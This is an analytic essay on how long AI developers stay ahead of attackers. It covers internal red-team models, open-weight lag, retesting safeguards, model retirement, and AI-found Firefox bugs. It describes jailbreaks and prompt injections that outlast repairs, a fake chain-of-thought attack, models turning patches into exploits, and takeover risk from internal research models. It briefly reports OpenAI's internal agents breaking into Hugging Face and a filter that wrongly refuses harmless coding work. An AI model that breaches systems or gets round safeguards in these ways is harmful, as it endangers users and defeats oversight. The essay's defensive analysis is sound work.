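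The essay proposes that developers give stronger protection to any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one. They would first list all their internal models, including versions without refusal training and versions they trained to be dangerous for research purposes. Such a list is useful because a model like GPT-Red, whose base model is no longer new, might still be more valuable than OpenAI's newest general model to a thief who wants to defeat safeguards.

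OpenAI's rules already require extra security during development for a model that has reached or is likely to reach its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The essay objects that a model can be riskier than any on the market and still fall short of that level, or that OpenAI may never evaluate the model. Stronger controls would make the work slower and less pleasant, so the essay advises companies to consult their staff to find controls they can tolerate.

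### When open-weight developers wait

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after vetted security partners had evaluated the model. The delay adds little to a lag of several months, but it gave defenders advance notice of what the model could do. During that time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

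Withholding GLM-5.3's weights permanently would have had a larger effect, though only on some skills. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on the general index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so attackers would have lost almost nothing in general capability. They would have lost most of the recent progress on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3. The open-weight lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so a company that withholds its model lengthens the lag only on skills where that model is clearly ahead.

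Companies change their minds about openness in both directions. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Meta once called open models the path forward, but by April 2026 it reportedly intended to keep its next generation closed at first and "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu went the other way after DeepSeek-R1's success and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. If the few companies near the frontier all stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow by a month every month until someone else caught up, though the models already published would remain available.

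### Delaying a closed release

A developer that holds a model back for three more months gains three months over attackers who use released closed models, as long as no rival releases something equally good. Its lead over attackers who use open-weight models may not change. If open-weight developers make progress independently, they will match the model on the same date regardless of when it is released. The time before release then grows by three months, but the open-weight lag, which is measured from release, shrinks by three. The total lead grows only to the extent that open-weight developers depend on distilling the released model.

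A long wait before release also makes followers look faster, which affects how to read the shorter catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues found. They reply that such waits are not new. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable, roughly half as long as OpenAI waited to release GPT-4.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures blog, makes the main argument against delay. It addresses a larger danger than jailbreaks, that an AI system or a few people who control one could take over. The essay argues that the decisive moment comes when a company lets an internal model automate its research, because that model shapes the goals of its successors. Delaying public release does not remove this risk, and it concentrates the model's power in one company while keeping the public and most outside researchers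 from seeing what the model can do. The essay adds that releasing a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a full release.

The essay acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a permanently large gap between internal and public models might give defenders the greatest advantage. But to keep that gap, a company would have to give up a lot of revenue and maintain the policy for years. If it then released a much stronger model all at once, society would be less prepared than after a series of small steps. According to the essay, the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly that it speeds up competitors' AI research, partly through distillation, but the benefits still outweigh this.

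One reader replied that internal models probably pose a much greater takeover risk than public ones. This supports slowing internal use, which the essay also recommends, more than it supports early release. The essay's conclusion is also weaker for someone concerned only with safeguards, because a developer can fix weaknesses before release without any attacker exploiting them. A few weeks for such fixes seem worthwhile even if the essay is right about longer delays.

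The two aims are partly compatible. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay proposes that companies release each model before using it for their own research. A company could still hold a model briefly to attack its safeguards, as long as it didn't use the model in its research before release. But it would give up most of the lead that comes from holding models longer, including the chance to test each model with its successor before launch.

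### AI that does AI research

If a developer's internal models speed up its research, it can pull ahead even when its rivals have as much computing power. Suppose the leader and its followers each gain 14 index points a year, and the leader is 8 points ahead. If its models then make it one and a half times as fast, it gains 21 points over the next year while the followers gain 14, and its lead grows to 15 points. The lag in months grows much less, from about 7 to 8.6, because the leader now gains more points each month.

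There is little evidence that AI-assisted research has started to give the leading developers a larger advantage. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from such research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. OpenAI credited automation with only part of its faster pretraining progress in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, down from 120 days in the previous period, but competition could also explain that. If the leaders already had a large advantage from AI-assisted research, followers should be taking longer to match their released models, and so far they are not. An advantage confined to unreleased models would not appear in that comparison.

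Followers also use AI in their research. Z.ai had agents build many of the simulated workspaces used to train GLM-5.3, and in some cases the reward signals. AI assistance lengthens the lead only if it helps the leaders more than the followers, which is likely if the leaders' internal models are better at research than any model followers can use. Releasing those models would let followers use them for research too.

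Anthropic has tried to release a model without giving rivals this help. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect an attempt at distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the model also has safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models, and that Anthropic described these safeguards in the system card but not in its announcement. If they work, attackers could get a new model on release day while rival developers would still lack much of its help with research.

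### How soon the lead could change

Attackers could end the lead in a day by stealing an internal model. A single open-weight release can narrow the lead for a particular skill. GLM-5.3 did this for building exploits, although it stayed well behind the best closed models on ExploitBench. Release decisions affect the lead within weeks or months. Changes in computing power take longer because companies need years to build data centres and chip factories.

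Distillation probably works within months, and sometimes faster. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable's outputs to improve Kimi K3, which came out about a month after Fable. If distillation matters as much as the closed developers claim, Anthropic's new defences should increase the open-weight lag during the first half of 2027, unless followers have found another equally good teacher model.

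AI-assisted research is the cause whose timing is hardest to predict. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks it could make a large difference as early as 2027, while Epoch AI expects only that it will matter within a few years.

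## What the lead is worth after release

A developer can test and repair a model's safeguards thoroughly before release, but customers may then use the model for a year or more while attackers get better models. How long the lead lasts depends on how far ahead the model used to run the tests was, how quickly attackers catch up, and whether the developer tests again.

### A timeline for one release

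Suppose a developer finishes its repairs on the day it releases a model. The model it used for testing is h months ahead of the best released closed models, and open-weight models trail closed ones by d months. Attackers who use released closed models reach the tested level h months after release. Attackers who use open-weight models reach it after

h + d months.

The table uses a lag of four to seven months, which is AISI's estimate for hacking, and a service life of 12 months.

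| Testing model's lead (h) | Users of released closed models catch up after | Open-weight attackers catch up after | Share of service life before open-weight attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 4 to 7 months | 33% to 58% |
| 2 months | 2 months | 6 to 9 months | 50% to 75% |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 to 11 months | 67% to 92% |

In the first row, the developer attacks its new model only with that same model, so it has no capability lead over its customers.

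The calculation assumes that the lag stays constant, that nobody steals the testing model, and that no rival releases an equally strong model early. If a rival did so one month after the release in the second row, users of closed models would catch up after one month instead of two. Open-weight attackers would probably catch up after five to eight months, because they could start learning from the rival's model sooner.

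A more doubtful assumption is that the developer found and repaired everything an equally capable attacker could find. GPT-Red's indirect injections still worked on GPT-5.6 almost 4 per cent of the time after the repairs. The six to nine months are therefore the time until attackers are as strong as the tester. Some attacks will succeed much earlier, and the safeguards do not suddenly fail at the end of that period.

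### Jailbreaks lose their value sooner

For prompt injection, the model's whole service life matters. An assistant that reads its user's email is worth attacking for as long as anyone uses it, because the attacker wants the user's data or money. In the second row of the table, the user faces private attackers at least as strong as the developer's tester for the last three to six months of the year.

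Attackers usually want a jailbreak for the model's capability. Once an open-weight model matches the released model, d months after release, they can get similar help without defeating the closed model's safeguards. Attackers using open-weight models reach the tested level only after h + d months, when they have little reason to jailbreak that model. The more serious threat comes from users of released closed models, who catch up after h months. With h = 2, they have two to five months in which they are as strong as the tester and the jailbreak would still give them capability they couldn't get from a downloadable model.

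This argument is weaker for amateurs, who can't run the largest open-weight models at home, and for skills where the open-weight lag is unusually long.

### How long models stay available

For recent models, the shortest time from release to retirement is about twelve months. The table measures this time from the date in each model's name, which is usually close to its release, to the retirement date in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* or OpenAI's equivalent schedule. The last column shows six to nine months as a share of that time.

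| Model | Start | Retirement | Service life | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 50% to 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 43% to 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 38% to 56% |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months | 30% to 45% |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | 27% to 41% |
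| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months | 21% to 31% |

Some of these models will stay available longer, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

Retiring a model sooner would shorten the period in which its safeguards face stronger attackers, but customers need time to move to another model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models, unless safety or legal concerns require less. If attackers using open-weight models caught up six to nine months after release, OpenAI would have to announce the retirement between release day and month three to retire the model at that point. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so it could wait until four to seven months after release.

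Neither company seems to time retirements this way. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it hopes to make old models publicly available again. If it does, attackers could target safeguards from 2024 or 2025 with models several generations newer than any Anthropic used to test them. People would have little reason to jailbreak such old models, but anyone who connected one to their email would take a considerable risk.

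### Testing again

A developer can restart the clock by attacking its released models with each new internal model. Suppose it does this every R months, and repairs take r months to reach users. Each round of testing protects against users of closed models for h months, but the next repairs arrive only after R + r months. To stay ahead of these attackers, the developer needs

h ≥ R + r,

and to stay ahead of open-weight attackers it needs

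h + d ≥ R + r.

If a developer tests every three months, takes two weeks to make repairs and has a two-month lead, attackers using closed models will have models as capable as the one in its last test for about six weeks in every three months. Attackers using open-weight models never catch up. Even a company without an internal model can stay ahead of open-weight attackers if it tests every three months with the best model on the market, because h is zero but d is at least four months. This is encouraging for smaller companies that build assistants on other people's models, though they would have no lead over attackers who use the same closed models.

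The clearest documented case of testing after release is OpenAI's repair of the Atlas browser agent. OpenAI trains updated agents mainly on the attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. It has not published how long the repair took or how long it lasted, so R and r are unknown for Atlas.

Developers can change filters without retraining the model. Claude Fable 5 was suspended under US export controls from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to dates on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic restored the model with a new filter for the kind of request that had concerned the government. The Decoder reports that this filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. A developer that keeps adding filters as attackers improve may therefore keep its safeguards strong but make its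 product gradually less useful.

Developers can also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Bounties attract people who work differently from the developer's own testers and may find what a strong model missed, though the payments don't extend the lead in capability. Released models still have many weaknesses to find. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two released closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

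### What Mozilla did with early access

AI developers seldom publish how many weaknesses they fix in a model's safeguards, but software companies do publish their security fixes. Mozilla's work on Firefox in spring 2026 is the best example of defenders using early access to a stronger model. Mozilla got the model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, one of that month's releases. Outsiders reported another 41. Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, each found about a third of the remaining 111. In total, Mythos Preview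 found roughly 300 of the 423.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, which means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under shared public identifiers whatever their severity, so a bug without its own identifier is not necessarily minor. *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026) describes almost all of the bugs as minor because only three got their own identifiers. Still, one serious bug is seldom enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker usually has to combine several to get through its layers of protection.

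The stronger model was only part of the reason for the jump. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* recounts that an earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. By the later scan, Mozilla had also built software that let models write and run tests to confirm each suspected bug, which filtered out the false alarms that had made earlier AI bug reports a nuisance. More than 100 people then contributed code to the fixes. An organisation with the same model but few engineers would have ended up with a long list of bugs it couldn't fix.

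Mozilla concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It argues that attackers benefited from flaws that only months of expert work could uncover, and that this advantage shrinks if a model can find the same flaws cheaply. But one strong model doesn't find them all. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but either way Mozilla needs to keep scanning with newer models.

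### When a fix gives the flaw away

A software fix protects users only once they install it. Until then, publishing the fix can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out which flaw it repaired. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. It used to be fairly safe because finding the flaw this way took skilled people weeks. In the security company Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, attackers needed a month or more for 16 of them.

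Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten the time from a published fix to a working exploit in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave the models 18 published fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model at the time, built exploits for two with its safeguards switched off. The median fix had been public for 19 days before Mozilla released the version of Firefox that contained it.

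Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from 21 fixes to Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000. No other model built one. Under Microsoft's automatic update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the update.

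The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections, so they didn't show that the model could attack a real user. Epoch AI went further in October 2026, with an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 defeated all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and no provider's safeguards intervened. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and the fastest took 12 hours, though Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing the set-up.

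This was about six months after Mozilla's record month of repairs. Mythos Preview had given Mozilla a lead of roughly four months over anyone with an open-weight model, and Mozilla used it better than most organisations could. The open-weight model still successfully attacked Mozilla's software. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla had either missed it or introduced it since the spring, and fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

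Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying the same model against Google's Chrome, and it failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a newer open-weight model might succeed. But the failure does suggest that some products can still withstand an attacker whose model is a few months behind.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one release and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit, users are exposed for about five days until the next release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove much of that exposure. Hospitals and factories often can't install updates within a week.

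### How well the comparison with software holds

Hosted AI models have a large advantage here because the developer can change a filter on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once without installing anything. The developer can withdraw a model just as quickly. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, a script that Willison was running got a normal reply at 18:57 and an error at 18:59. The developer also doesn't publish its new filter, so attackers can see that an old attack has stopped working but can't study the filter for clues.

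The advantage is smaller for businesses that build products on a model. They often choose a dated version, such as the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025, so that its behaviour won't change unexpectedly. The model's developer can strengthen the filters around that version, but retraining it would cause the kind of change these businesses want to avoid. Anthropic's schedule includes a "legacy" stage, in which a model remains available but no longer receives updates.

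Keeping old versions available can create something very like a patch gap. In July 2026 OpenAI published its results on the fake chain-of-thought attack, which nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 but seldom on GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep GPT-5.1 available until April 2027, almost nine months after it disclosed the weakness. Filters may stop some of these attacks, but a business that still uses GPT-5.1 is relying on a model with a known flaw that has been largely fixed in GPT-5.6.

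Repairs to a model are also less certain than repairs to a program. A programmer who fixes a bug can rerun the input that caused a crash and confirm that it no longer does. Retraining a model on a successful attack often helps against similar attacks too, but the model may still fail on a wording nobody has tried. Developers may also have to repeat much of the work for the next model, as GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker resistance to jailbreaks suggests.

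Some repairs rely less on finding every attack. Security researchers had several times escaped Firefox's protections by tampering with shared objects inside the browser. Mozilla redesigned the browser to lock these objects by default, and later found in its logs that AI models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. Atlas's agent is similarly designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and people can use it without logging in to their accounts. A stronger attacker may be better at fooling the agent, but still can't use it to send an email from an account it has no access to. Measures like these should last longer than repairs based on particular attacks, though users who get tired of confirmation requests may approve them without reading.

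### Who shares the lead

Only a small group of defenders gets to use the strongest models early. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners. After government approval, it restored access to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, but only for a set of US organisations. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders with two levels of access. Daybreak has included GPT-6 Cyber since 5 November.

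People without access can still benefit if the partners maintain widely used software. Firefox has about 200 million users, and none of them needed Mythos Preview to receive the fixes. A hospital with custom-built software gets no such help. Even with access, it may not have the staff to use a stronger model, since many organisations already have known weaknesses they haven't had time to fix.

OpenAI's customers benefit from the safeguard repairs that GPT-Red led to, but OpenAI doesn't let them use GPT-Red to attack their own products. Those products can have their own weaknesses because each connects the model to different tools and data. A company that builds a shopping assistant on GPT-5.6 has to test it with models that attackers can also use.

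People disagree about whether partners' early access makes much difference to society. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical security flaws, which some people called Black October, then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He expects an expensive period of adjustment rather than a collapse.

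The events of October are inconclusive. More reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding and fixing more, and Lambert offers no evidence that attackers used GLM-5.3 to cause the wave. He also leaves out what the partners did with their months of early access. If Mythos had been available to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same 271 Firefox bugs while Mozilla was still fixing them.

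Defenders outside these programmes can be worse off than the capability lag suggests, because safeguards may stop them from using even the models they can buy. When OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model released less than a month earlier, which it ran on its own machines.

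Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after the alarm was raised, which let the team reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Press accounts have exaggerated the model's part in the defence. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used it to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that an AI-assisted monitoring system raised the alarm, and doesn't name the model behind it. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already containing the attack and investigating it with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

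Hugging Face advises other defenders, before an attack, to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. Doing so also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data on their own machines. Hugging Face stresses that it isn't arguing against safeguards on closed models.
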